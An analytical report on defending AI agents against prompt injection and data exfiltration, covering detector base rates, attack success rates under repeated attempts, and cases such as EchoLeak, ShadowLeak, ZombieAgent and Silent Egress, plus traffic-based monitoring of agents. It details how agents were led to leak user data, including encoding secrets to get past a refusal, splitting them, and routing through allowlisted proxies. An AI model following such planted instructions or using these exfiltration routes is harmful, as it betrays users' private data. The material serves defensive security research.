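Detection also depends on the format of the page. For some kinds of attack, such as text that tells the model to take on a new role, recall was about 14 to 16 points lower in Markdown, even though the full injection was still there. The open model GPT-OSS 20B detected 74% of attacks in its best single format and 88% when an alert in any of three formats counted, but the second method also includes the false alarms from all three formats.

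When a detector checks a page piece by piece, the chance of a false positive grows with the number of pieces. *WAInjectBench* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 2.48% per text segment for one combined detector. Pages in one of its data sets had 6.7 segments on average, so the rate per page would be about 15.5% if the errors were independent.

One advantage of working with segments is that an operator can remove the suspicious passage and keep the rest. *WebSentinel* (2026) presents a detector that first picks out suspicious segments and then checks each against the rest of the page. The detector beat earlier methods at detecting and locating injections, but the paper leaves stronger adaptive attacks for future work.

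### What an alert is worth

Suppose a filter has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, about as good as the best result in the table. If it screens 10 million pages and one in 100,000 contains an injection, close to the rate in the crawl, it flags 99 of the 100 injected pages and 99,999 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 100,098 alerts are real, or roughly one in a thousand.

Even perfect recall would add only one true alert. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, more than 800 times lower than BrowseSafe-Guard's best result.

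An operator can review fewer alerts by considering what each agent can do. An agent that can only write a summary can mislead its user, but it can't send files or spend money. If agents that can do those things read 200,000 of the 10 million pages, the operator could review only the alerts from those 200,000.

| Pages under review | Injected pages | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
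| All 10 million | 100 | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| 200,000, with the same share injected | 2 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.1% |
| 200,000, with one in 1,000 injected | 200 | 198 | 1,998 | 9% |

The number of alerts falls by a factor of 50, but precision improves only if the selected pages contain more injections than average. That is plausible for attacks aimed at data or money. The operator has to consider every tool the agent might use later in the run, because the page stays in the context window after the first answer.

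A person can't review 100,000 pages to find 99 attacks. A program can block flagged pages automatically, but false alarms can then disrupt the user's tasks. Chen and colleagues placed BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent and replaced every flagged page with a notice. The classifier blocked 6.9% of clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%.

### How well models resist by themselves

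The last check is the model that reads the page, which is trained to prioritize the user's instructions over fetched text. This check adds no delay. Because it usually produces no alert, researchers measure the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that achieve their goal, instead of recall.

The rate depends heavily on how often the attacker can try. Some of the figures below come from VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which cite system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model. The BrowseSafe++ figures come from Chen and colleagues.

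| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| The same, with added safeguards | not given | 57.1% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | not given |
| The same, with added safeguards | 2.09% | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | not given | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | not given | 2.0% after 15 |
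| Claude Sonnet 5, BrowseSafe++ | 2.05% | 30.66% after up to 64 |
| GPT-5.5, BrowseSafe++ | 0.49% | 65.23% after up to 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BrowseSafe++ | 2.93% | 92.87% after up to 64 |

A low attack success rate on the first attempt doesn't predict a low rate later. GPT-5.5 resisted the original injections better than Sonnet 5 but failed more than twice as often once the attacker could revise them. Repeated attempts are also not independent. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. In fact, at least one succeeded in only 78.6% of scenarios, so some scenarios withstood every attempt.

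Results also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. The newer Opus 4.8 did worse on the coding tests in its system card, probably because the tests were harder rather than because the model is weaker.

Opus 5, from July 2026, has the best published result. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against it as a browser agent across 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, but the sample is small. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol is 97.13% robust to indirect injection and 99.99% robust to direct injection. A single score like this doesn't show what happens when an attacker tries again.

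Outside tests are less reassuring. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and its attacks succeeded on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results. Gray Swan, whose benchmark appears in the table, is also an outside company but works closely with the developers. Staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government AI institutes co-wrote an analysis of a large public competition in indirect injection (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

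The definition of success can change a result as much as the choice of model. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues used a looser definition that counted any movement toward the planted instruction, including a change of tone or format, and told the agents not to pause for confirmation. Sonnet 5 both flagged the injection and followed it on 19.7% of the pages with valid results in both this test and the classification test. The 2.05% in the table counts only cases where the attacker's whole goal was achieved. Repeated attacks on Sonnet 5 also succeeded much less often when they had to change something, such as a file or a message, than when they only had to alter the answer (7.9% against 40.6%).

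Across 15 models, when a model followed an injection while doing another task, it had flagged the same injection in the classification test 74% of the time. Models can often recognise an attack when that is their only task, which is a good reason to run detection as a separate step, even with the same model.

### Do several layers help?

Filters that do well on fixed tests do worse against attackers who adapt. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the original injected pages, but attackers with up to 64 attempts succeeded on 84.2% of tasks against the agent it protected.

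Defenders reply that no single layer has to stop every attack. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet", in a remark that Willison (2026) posted in July. In a longer version in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, Cherny puts the success rate of injections at about zero when the model's training is combined with injection probes and Auto Mode in Anthropic's coding agent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls another Anthropic result, a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker, a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. It also reports that other AI providers combine prevention and detection with limits on the damage. Blocking outgoing requests is one such limit and can work even when every filter has missed the injection.

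The BrowseSafe-Guard experiment supports the claim that adding layers of defense increases the effort an attack takes. With eight attempts, attackers succeeded on 60% of tasks with the filter and 79% without it. The filter raised the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each complete failure as 64. Seven extra attempts take an automated attacker very little effort, but they matter more when each one is a real email or comment that may trigger an alert.

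Someone who posts an injection on a public page usually can't see whether it worked and try again, so tests that allow repeated attempts may overstate the danger from such pages. But many agents are commercial products, and an attacker can test an injection on their own copy of the agent before publishing it. In that case, limits on attempts protect only agents whose tools and filters the attacker can't reproduce.

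Multiplying the layers' failure rates can also underestimate how many attacks get through. The original injections succeeded on 4.0% of tasks without the filter, and the filter missed 5.5% of the injected pages. If the two layers failed independently, about 0.2% of attacks would get through, but the measured rate was 1.4%. Attacks that deceive the model may also be harder for the filter to recognise. Some attacks succeeded even when the filter blocked the page, including some meant only to disrupt the user's task.

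## Can monitoring of outgoing traffic stop data leaking through an AI system?

Even if an injection gets past every filter, the attacker still has to get the data out, and an operator can block that step without recognising the attack. Allowing only a short list of destinations works well for agents that need a few known sites. It works much less well for agents that browse freely, and it fails if a permitted site passes the data on to someone else. Searching outgoing requests for secrets is weaker still, because a model can encode a secret or split it up. Both checks have to be able to block a request before it leaves, because a single request can leak the data and reading a log afterwards is too late to stop it.

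### How a leak happens

An agent can leak data when it reads text written by an attacker, has access to private data and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak. For example, an agent that reads strangers' web pages but has no access to private data has nothing to leak.

Private data can leave without an email or an upload. As in the earlier example of the planted comment, it can be part of a web address, which the server's owner then reads in the log. Microsoft (2025) lists several variants: images that a browser loads automatically, links that the user clicks, and tools that write to public places. An attacker can even learn one bit of information from whether the agent called a certain tool.

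Sometimes a program other than the agent makes the request that leaks the data. PromptArmor found that messaging apps with link previews can leak data when an agent posts a link, because the app fetches the address to build the preview. Willison describes a similar case in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. Images in those emails could leak data when the user's mail program displayed them. The agent's log of tool calls would contain only a message to its own user.

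Security researchers call a program a *confused deputy* when it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority gets the program to misuse it. For example, the author of a web page can't read the user's files, but an AI agent can, and it may do so on the page's instructions. Ordinary permission checks don't prevent this, because the request comes from the agent, which is allowed to make it.

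### Silent Egress

In *Silent Egress*, eBay researchers Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often an unprotected agent leaks data in this way and how often anyone would notice. They built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters, and put secrets such as an API key (a password for programs) directly into its context window. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page, and the agent program automatically fetched the page and added its text and metadata to the context window. Instructions on the page told the agent to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled, for instance as a "connectivity" check.

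The instructions appeared in the page's title, description, body or link text, and told the agent to send the secret either whole or in four pieces. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, which forward a visitor from one address to another. Each of the 16 combinations was tested 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

The agent contacted the researchers' server in 423 runs, or 88% (the paper's abstract gives 0.89). Redirects made almost no difference. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer was harmless, so checking only the answer would have missed them.

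In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the researchers' server, which shows that the injections caused the requests. Lan and colleagues also take this as evidence that outgoing traffic is a very clean signal, but the harmless pages didn't contain the server's address, so the agent had no way to find it. A real monitor has to work without having the attacker's address in advance, and the false positive rate of such a monitor is still unknown.

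Splitting the secret made leaks harder to see and less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when it had to send the secret whole, and in 185 of 240 when it had to split it. The share of runs with recognisable sensitive data in the first request fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. The paper also reports 15.8% for the first three requests together, which can't be right under its own definition, because any run that counts for the first request also counts for the first three. The paper doesn't give the share of runs in which all four pieces arrived, so readers can't tell how often the attacker would have got the whole secret.

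Lan and colleagues then tested each defence 30 times against the easiest attack, an unsplit leak with the instructions in the body of the page.

| Defence | Runs with an attempted leak | Runs with a leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt that forbids following web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
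| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter on words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter on random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The broad difference between prompts and network controls is believable. A prompt only makes it less likely that the model attempts a leak, whereas the allowlist blocked the request even though the model attempted a leak in every run. But the perfect scores are weak evidence of how the network defences would do against a competent attacker. The researchers chose an attacker's domain that was clearly outside the allowlist, so the allowlist couldn't fail. The paper calls its filter on suspicious addresses "redirect detection", but the filter doesn't follow redirects. It blocks numerical addresses, certain domain endings and paths that contain words like "collect", which appears in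 the paper's own example of an attack and which an attacker would replace with another word.

The two content filters check a request after the model has written it, so they shouldn't change how often the model tries to leak data. Yet attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with one filter and 0% with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when such monitoring is active, but they don't explain how it would know about the filter. Some other difference between the runs seems a more likely cause.

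The filter on random-looking values uses Shannon entropy, which is higher when a string has many different characters in similar proportions:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is character i's share of the string. The filter blocks values longer than ten characters with an entropy above 4.0 bits per character. The paper's example key, SECRET_API_KEY_12345, has an entropy of about 3.85, so the filter would let it through. It would also let through the four-character pieces of a split key, because they are too short. The researchers tested no defence against split leaks, so their claim that splitting gets past data filters is plausible but unmeasured.

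The 88% figure probably doesn't apply to current products. Lan and colleagues say they favoured the attacker to get a clear baseline. They used one small model with a minimal system prompt, did not clean the web text, and had a secret already in the context window. They also argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better.

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) gives that argument mixed support. When attacks were plainly worded, the older OpenAI model GPT-4o leaked a fake secret in none of 200 runs, while a small Llama model leaked it in 19.5% of runs. When Rahman and Kim reworded the leak as a routine technical step, such as adding a signature, GPT-4o leaked in 40% of runs. In separate tests by Chen and colleagues, newer models did much better against unrevised injections.

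Rahman and Kim's results also show how much a protective prompt's effectiveness depends on its wording. GPT-4o leaked in 31.9% of runs with an ordinary confidentiality rule and 38.1% without one, a difference within the normal variation between runs. With a rule against sending the secret "in any form", it never leaked. When the rule listed forbidden behaviours but left out that phrase, it leaked in 48.8% of runs.

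### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

Two flaws that researchers found in commercial products in 2025 show how these leaks get past real defences. One, *EchoLeak*, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's email, files and chats to answer questions. Ravia (2025), who led the work at Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, describes the flaw in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

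The attack began with an email whose instructions were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier didn't flag them. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It then followed the instructions and put an image in its answer, with sensitive data in the image's address. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links and images from answers, but it missed those written in a less common format.

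The browser then tried to load the image without any click. Another defence was an allowlist of the domains from which Copilot's page could load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any outside address on request. It passed the request, with the data, to the attacker.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and a public advisory followed on 11 June. SC Media reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips this kind of link and image from incoming outside content. In 2026 Microsoft issued another advisory, *CVE-2026-42824*, for a different Copilot flaw that could disclose information over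 a network, which it had also fixed before publication.

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account. An email contained hidden instructions to find an employee's name and address and open a URL containing them. The agent refused the first versions but complied after the researchers told it to encode the data first, supposedly for security. The agent opened the URL from OpenAI's servers, so unlike EchoLeak, the attack did not involve the user's browser.

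Radware reports a 100% success rate but doesn't give the number of tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes an email with the same wording and reports that it worked 50% of the time in testing. The two companies may have tested different versions of the email or the agent. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked the case as resolved on 3 September.

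The two leaks would have left very different traces.

| Observation point | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company's DNS logs | A lookup of a Microsoft Teams address | Only the user's normal connection to ChatGPT |
| Company's decrypting proxy | The image request, with the stolen data in its address | The user's question and the finished report |
| User's device | A browser loading an image from Microsoft | A browser showing a report |
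| Vendor's servers | The email, the answer and the onward request to the attacker | The email, the tool call and the request to the attacker |

A company could therefore have recorded EchoLeak only if it decrypted traffic to Microsoft, and it would then have had to pick out one image request to a trusted domain. Ravia writes that, to Aim Labs' knowledge, administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. ShadowLeak took place in OpenAI's cloud, so only OpenAI could have blocked it.

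### What an allowlist stops

An allowlist checks only where a request is going, so wording or encoding the content differently doesn't help an attacker. Rahman and Kim give their allowlist an attack success rate of 0% "by construction", meaning that the result follows from the rule and needs no experiment. That guarantee holds only if every request goes through the check and no permitted destination passes data on.

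The first condition depends on where the check is made. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, offers a fetch tool that rejects any host not on its list before making a network call. However, an agent with a command line could connect without using that tool. CNCF, a foundation for open-source infrastructure software, published an example that prevents this by sending all of an agent's traffic through one proxy, which logs each request, while a firewall drops traffic sent any other way. In the test, the proxy permitted two sites.

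Internal destinations need blocking as well. An agent on a company server can often reach databases and administrative pages that outsiders can't. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends denying all outgoing requests by default and blocking private addresses, internal DNS names and cloud metadata services unless the agent clearly needs them. (Metadata services give programs information about the machine they run on, sometimes including credentials.)

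A DNS lookup can also leak data by itself. Microsoft notes that an attacker can have data placed in a subdomain, the part of a web address before the main domain. The computer has to look up the whole name, and the lookup normally ends at a name server that the domain's owner controls, so the data may arrive there even if a firewall blocks the connection that would follow. To prevent this, an operator has to check each name before the lookup and stop the agent from querying outside DNS servers directly. Limiting the number and length of lookups would slow the leak but not stop it. Lan and colleagues left DNS out of their tests, and Rahman and Kim's tools recorded requests without sending them, so neither paper measured how well these limits work.

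Redirects can bypass a program that checks only the first address. Tenable, another security company, found that an earlier safety check in ChatGPT always allowed bing.com links. Bing's search results use bing.com links that forward the visitor to the listed site, so an attacker with a site in Bing's index could get a link past the check. A program can prevent this by checking each address in the chain against the list before following it. That would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the Teams service fetched the attacker's address itself instead of forwarding the browser to it.

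Trusted sites that accept uploads are harder to deal with. Code repositories, file-sharing services and online forms all store what visitors send, and an attacker can have an account there like anyone else. If an agent may write to such a site, it can put private data where the attacker can read it, and the traffic goes only to an approved domain. A rule about domains can't separate the company's account from the attacker's. The image allowlist that EchoLeak defeated had this problem too. It permitted every subdomain of SharePoint, Microsoft's service for hosting company sites, and an earlier version of the attack used a SharePoint site that belonged to the attacker. (It worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the site, which is why Aim Labs kept looking.)

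A company can write narrower rules, such as permitting one repository instead of a whole code-hosting service, or allowing reading but not writing. Enforcing them requires seeing the full address and the type of request, which usually takes a decrypting proxy or a tool gateway. The rules must also be updated as sites add features. It's hard to know in advance that an obscure service on a permitted domain will fetch outside addresses, and Microsoft missed one on its own domains.

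Strict lists cause few problems for an agent that only updates a customer database, because its destinations are known. An agent meant to research any subject on the open web would lose most of its sources. Rahman and Kim say their experiment can't show how often real work fits within a closed list, and none of the other tests measured that either. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) also objects that strict lists produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

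Operators can avoid part of this drawback by splitting the work between two agents. One could browse freely without access to private data, and the other could have access to private data but be limited to a short allowlist. This protects the data only if text from the open web doesn't pass unchecked to the second agent. Anthropic's documentation similarly recommends using its own fetching tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

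### Searching for sensitive data

If the destinations have to stay open, a program can search the requests instead. Companies already do this with *data loss prevention* (DLP) software, which looks for data such as card numbers, passwords and marked documents in outgoing traffic. The software needs readable text, so it has to run at a decrypting proxy, at a tool gateway or inside the agent program. Microsoft also applies DLP policies earlier, where they can stop Copilot from summarising labelled files. This use is probably stronger, because Copilot can't leak data that never enters its context window.

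Rahman and Kim tested how well searching for a secret works when the secret is encoded. They used web pages with instructions for GPT-4o to send a fake secret, either as plain text or in one of five altered forms, such as reversed. Without a filter, 56.7% of runs leaked the secret. A filter that searched for the exact secret lowered this only slightly, to 50.0%, because it caught just the plain version. A filter that undid all five alterations before searching stopped every leak.

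The researchers then tried three encodings that the better filter was not built to handle. One, a simple letter substitution, leaked in every run. The other two never leaked, even without a filter, so the filter stopped nothing in this test. A defender can add more decoders, but an attacker needs only one encoding that the model can write and the filter can't decode.

False alarms are another problem, and these tests don't measure them well. A made-up secret never appears in ordinary traffic, so a filter that searches for it will rarely raise a false alarm. But real private data is often sent for good reasons. An agent that books a flight has to send the traveller's passport number to the airline, and a filter that searches only for the number can't distinguish that request from one that sends it to a thief.

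To catch split leaks, a monitor has to remember earlier output. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a detector that estimates how much secret information each output of the model reveals and keeps a running total. If Îₜ is the estimate for turn t and B is the permitted budget, the detector blocks the output once

(Î₁ + Î₂ + … + Îₜ) / B ≥ 1

It removes the most suspicious words once 90% of the budget is used. The test set for this part has 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight small leaks. A running total is a sensible way to deal with leaks that are split into small pieces, but it depends on the estimates, and an encoding the estimator doesn't recognise would add little to the total.

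The leak may also look like part of the task. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies models that an attacker tampered with before installation. The attack hides stolen data in web requests relevant to the user's question, and three kinds of protection that inspect retrieved text failed to stop it. The paper proposes allowlists with limits for each tool on the volume of data and on random-looking content in addresses. It also suggests requiring special permission to use a tool that reads private memory and a tool that sends data out in the same run. It doesn't test these proposals. An agent program could also label a secret when it enters the system and follow the label, so that encoding the secret would no longer hide it.

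### Rules on which addresses an agent may open

AI companies have looked for a rule that lets an agent browse freely but stops it from putting private data into a web address. After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it had received them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company's researchers got around this. The attacker supplied many ready-made addresses, and the agent leaked the data by opening particular ones. Radware reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

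Any rule that lets the agent choose among the attacker's addresses leaves a channel of this kind. If an agent makes n requests and each can go to any of N addresses, its choices can convey at most

n × log₂ N bits

Ten requests, each to one of 1,000 addresses, can therefore carry about 100 bits. That is enough for a ten-digit phone number, which needs about 33 bits, but not for a random 20-character key of letters and digits, which needs about 119. Limiting the number of requests reduces the leak in proportion, while limiting the number of addresses has a much smaller effect because the bits per request depend on the logarithm of that number.

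OpenAI's rule of January 2026 relies on a public index instead. A crawler builds the index from addresses it finds on the open web, without access to users' conversations. ChatGPT can automatically open any address in the index, since an address that was already public is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. For any other address, the system either tells the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning. This also deals with part of the redirect problem, because the system checks the exact address rather than the reputation of its domain.

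Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the rule a significant improvement but not a complete solution. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who owns the blog, reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. An attacker can still get ready-made addresses into the index by publishing them on an ordinary website and waiting for the crawler. Rehberger suggests an agent shouldn't open the same address twice in one session. That would help a lot against an attacker with a few dozen indexed pages but very little against one with thousands.

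According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in search results, and not ones it has composed itself. Developers can also set an allowlist and a maximum number of fetches, though there was no default maximum. The documentation warns that some risk remains, and also warns about lookalike domains, in which a letter from another alphabet makes a false address look like a permitted one.

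The version of the rule in that documentation also accepted addresses from pages that Claude had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used this to lead Claude through a series of links on a site he had made, and had learned the user's name, home city and employer. The site also used cloaking, showing the instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and fixed it by no longer letting the tool follow links inside fetched pages. This limits the tool's usefulness, since following links from one page to the next is a large part of browsing.

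The rules seem to have made leaks harder. Rahman and Kim tried their attack pages on the ChatGPT product and got no leaks in 48 valid trials, although the same wordings succeeded in up to 100% of runs against GPT-4o on its own. They can't say which safeguard was responsible, or even whether the product used the same model. The trials checked only whether the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply, so they didn't test requests that send data out silently. With only 48 trials, the true leak rate could be as high as 7.4%.

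A rule also protects only the parts of a product that apply it. OpenAI added its first check on addresses in December 2023, but Rehberger found that the company's macOS and iOS apps lacked it. He expects the same problem with the new rule, because every team that builds a feature with web access has to know about the check and use it.

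## What can encrypted traffic reveal without being decrypted?

Encrypted traffic can reveal which AI service a program uses, what kind of task it is doing and sometimes the topic of a conversation. It is much less useful for telling malicious agents from harmless ones, unless the attack travels over the network. Other observers on the route, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can use the same signals. Measures that protect users from these observers also leave less information for a company that monitors its own agents.

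### What stays visible

TLS hides the words of a message but not its length. As McDonald and Bar Or explain in *Whisper Leak* (2025), modern encryption leaves a simple relation between the two sizes:

size(encrypted message) = size(original message) + C

Here C is a small constant. The relation matters for language models because most services *stream* their answers, sending each token (a word or part of a word) or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. An observer therefore sees a series of packets whose sizes depend on the tokens' lengths and whose timing depends on the model's speed.

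In a model call, the agent program uploads the context window to the provider and receives a long run of small packets. A page fetch adds a name lookup and a connection to another site, usually with a short request and a larger download. Searches can be harder to spot. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that it passes searches to the model provider, so a search looks mostly like another model call on the network.

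Tools running in the cloud also affect the traffic between the user and the agent. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) that image generation produces some text, then a pause, then a large burst of data. Drawing a diagram produces some text, one call containing the whole layout and a long idle period. Plain conversation flows fairly evenly.

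The start of a connection also reveals information. *TLS client fingerprints* such as JA3 and JA4 summarise the options that a program offers in its first message, which depend mainly on its software library. An agent and an ordinary script that use the same library can have the same fingerprint, so a fingerprint alone can't identify an agent. Encrypted Client Hello hides the server's name, but Canale and Soulis point out that observers may still be able to identify the server from its address or DNS lookups.

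### How a classifier learns from traffic

To train a classifier, researchers run known tasks, record the traffic, and label each recording with its task. A program turns the recordings into numbers, and the classifier learns which patterns go with which label. The researchers then test the classifier on recordings they didn't use for training.

Summary statistics of encrypted traffic can reveal which language model produced an answer. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) calculated 168 statistics for each exchange, including packet sizes, gaps between packets and *bursts*, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. Using all 168, their classifier identified which of ten models had answered in 95.7% of cases. It reached 94.2% with burst statistics alone, but only 30.2% with total volume and direction.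 The way a service splits its answer into packets therefore identifies the model far better than the answer's length does. The researchers tested small open models on their own server, so the figures may not apply to commercial services.

Other classifiers process packets in sequence. Deep Fingerprinting, a neural network designed to recognise websites from encrypted traffic, uses the directions of up to 5,000 packets, but not their sizes or exact times. The alternation of outgoing and incoming packets still shows roughly where requests, answers and downloads occurred.

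### Can a classifier find malicious agents?

ANT, released in the autumn of 2026, is the most direct test so far. Li and colleagues recorded 3,114 agent runs across 20 tasks, using three agent programs with five models. Seventeen tasks were ordinary, such as fixing bugs, answering questions from the web, checking scientific claims and booking trains. In the other three, the agent had to write attack code, break out of a restricted programming environment or attack a deliberately vulnerable web shop. In ANT, "malicious" means that the user asked for something harmful, so the study doesn't test whether traffic reveals an agent hijacked by a planted instruction.

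Li and colleagues trained 13 existing methods on this traffic. They masked the network addresses so that the methods couldn't memorise destinations. The test set had 189 benign runs and 20 malicious ones. The table shows seven of the methods, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Malicious runs caught (of 20) | Benign runs flagged (of 189) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
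| Calling every run benign | 90.4% | 0 | 0 |
| AWF | 90.4% | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 | 0 |
| YaTC | 92.8% | 5 | 0 |
| NetMamba | 92.8% | 5 | 0 |
| TFusion | 93.3% | 6 | 0 |
| TrafficFormer | 93.3% | 6 | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 | 2 |

All 13 methods had an accuracy above 90%, but a program that labeled every run benign would too, and AWF did no better than such a program. Seven of the methods detected fewer than half of the malicious runs. The most accurate method, Tik-Tok, uses packet timing as well as direction and made four errors in 209 runs.

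YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer caught nearly all the attacks on the web shop but none of the runs that involved malicious code or sandbox evasion. An agent that attacks a website has to scan it and send it unusual requests, which produces distinctive traffic. When an agent writes malicious code, the harmful part is in the text of the model's answer, which encryption hides. Attempts to escape a sandbox happen mostly on the machine itself. Network traffic from these two kinds of runs looks like traffic from ordinary programming, except perhaps that the agent retries and changes its approach more often.

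These four methods also classify each connection separately and then combine the results, which probably makes such repetition hard to detect. Tik-Tok and three other methods that analyze the whole run did fairly well on all three kinds of misuse.

ANT also tested whether the methods could recognise harmless activity. The best one matched a run to the correct one of five broad scenarios 72.7% of the time, and the worst 43.1%. Across all methods, 35% of the runs that assessed scientific evidence were labelled as general question answering, since both tasks consist mainly of searching, reading and writing an answer. Identifying single steps was harder. With 47 types of step, accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 46.2%, and more than 91% of each method's correct answers were in the ten most common types. A language model assigned the step labels, so some of the apparent errors may be due to wrong labels.

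### How far to trust these rates

Deep Fingerprinting had a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.011. In the test set, 17 of its 19 alerts were real. If one run in 1,000 were malicious, its precision would be

(0.85 × 0.001) / (0.85 × 0.001 + 0.011 × 0.999) ≈ 7%

so about 13 in 14 alerts would be false.

Even the 7% precision is very uncertain, because the false positive rate is based on only two false alarms in 189 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.1% to 3.8%, so at one malicious run in 1,000, precision could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Recall is also uncertain, with an interval of about 62% to 97%. The finding about web attacks is based on even fewer cases. The four methods that caught nearly all the web attacks and nothing else found five or six malicious runs each, so the test set must have contained only about that many web attacks.

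The split between training and test data may also have made the task easier. The 3,114 runs came from 659 task instances, and Li and colleagues divided the runs at random within each task. Many test runs probably repeated an instance from the training data, perhaps with a different agent.

Traffic classifiers often do much worse on a new network. In *NetAgent*, Fu, Song and Gao (2026) trained existing methods to find web attacks in one public data set and tested them on another. The best method built for a single task had an F1 score of 2.74%. In another test, adding five times as much real background traffic lowered the best single-task method's score by about 75 points. Their system, in which language models choose and combine analysis tools, scored 90% on the unfamiliar data, and its score fell by only about five points when the background traffic was added. The tests used conventional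 attacks rather than AI agents' traffic, and the data sets are old enough that the language models may have learned about them in training.

Pouryousef and colleagues found a milder version of the problem with AI agents. Their classifier recognised what task a team of agents was doing in 83% of cases when the team was organised as in training. Accuracy fell to 52% when agents that had communicated directly in training worked through a central planner instead, or vice versa. A company that changes its agent software would probably have to collect new recordings and retrain its monitor.

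### What an eavesdropper can learn

An eavesdropper can use the same methods on someone else's traffic. Zhang and colleagues' system, AgentPrint, identified which of 50 cloud agents a person was using with an F1 score of 0.866. It recognised five kinds of agent behaviour with a score of 0.924.

The agents someone uses can reveal more about them. A person who often consults a diagnosis agent may be a doctor. Zhang and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 groups and let their system make three guesses per user. At least one guess was right for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where AI use is likely, and for 58.9% across all occupations. For 49 real participants, the system was right in 69.1% of cases, based on which agents they preferred. Three random guesses would include the right group about 25% of the time.

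Traffic can also reveal parts of the conversation. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 attack in which Weiss and colleagues estimated the length of each token from packet sizes, then used a language model to guess sentences whose tokens had those lengths. The attack reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

Sending several tokens at once makes this harder, but McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft showed that topics can still leak. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, repeating each version 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. Their classifiers had to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that summarises precision across all levels of recall.

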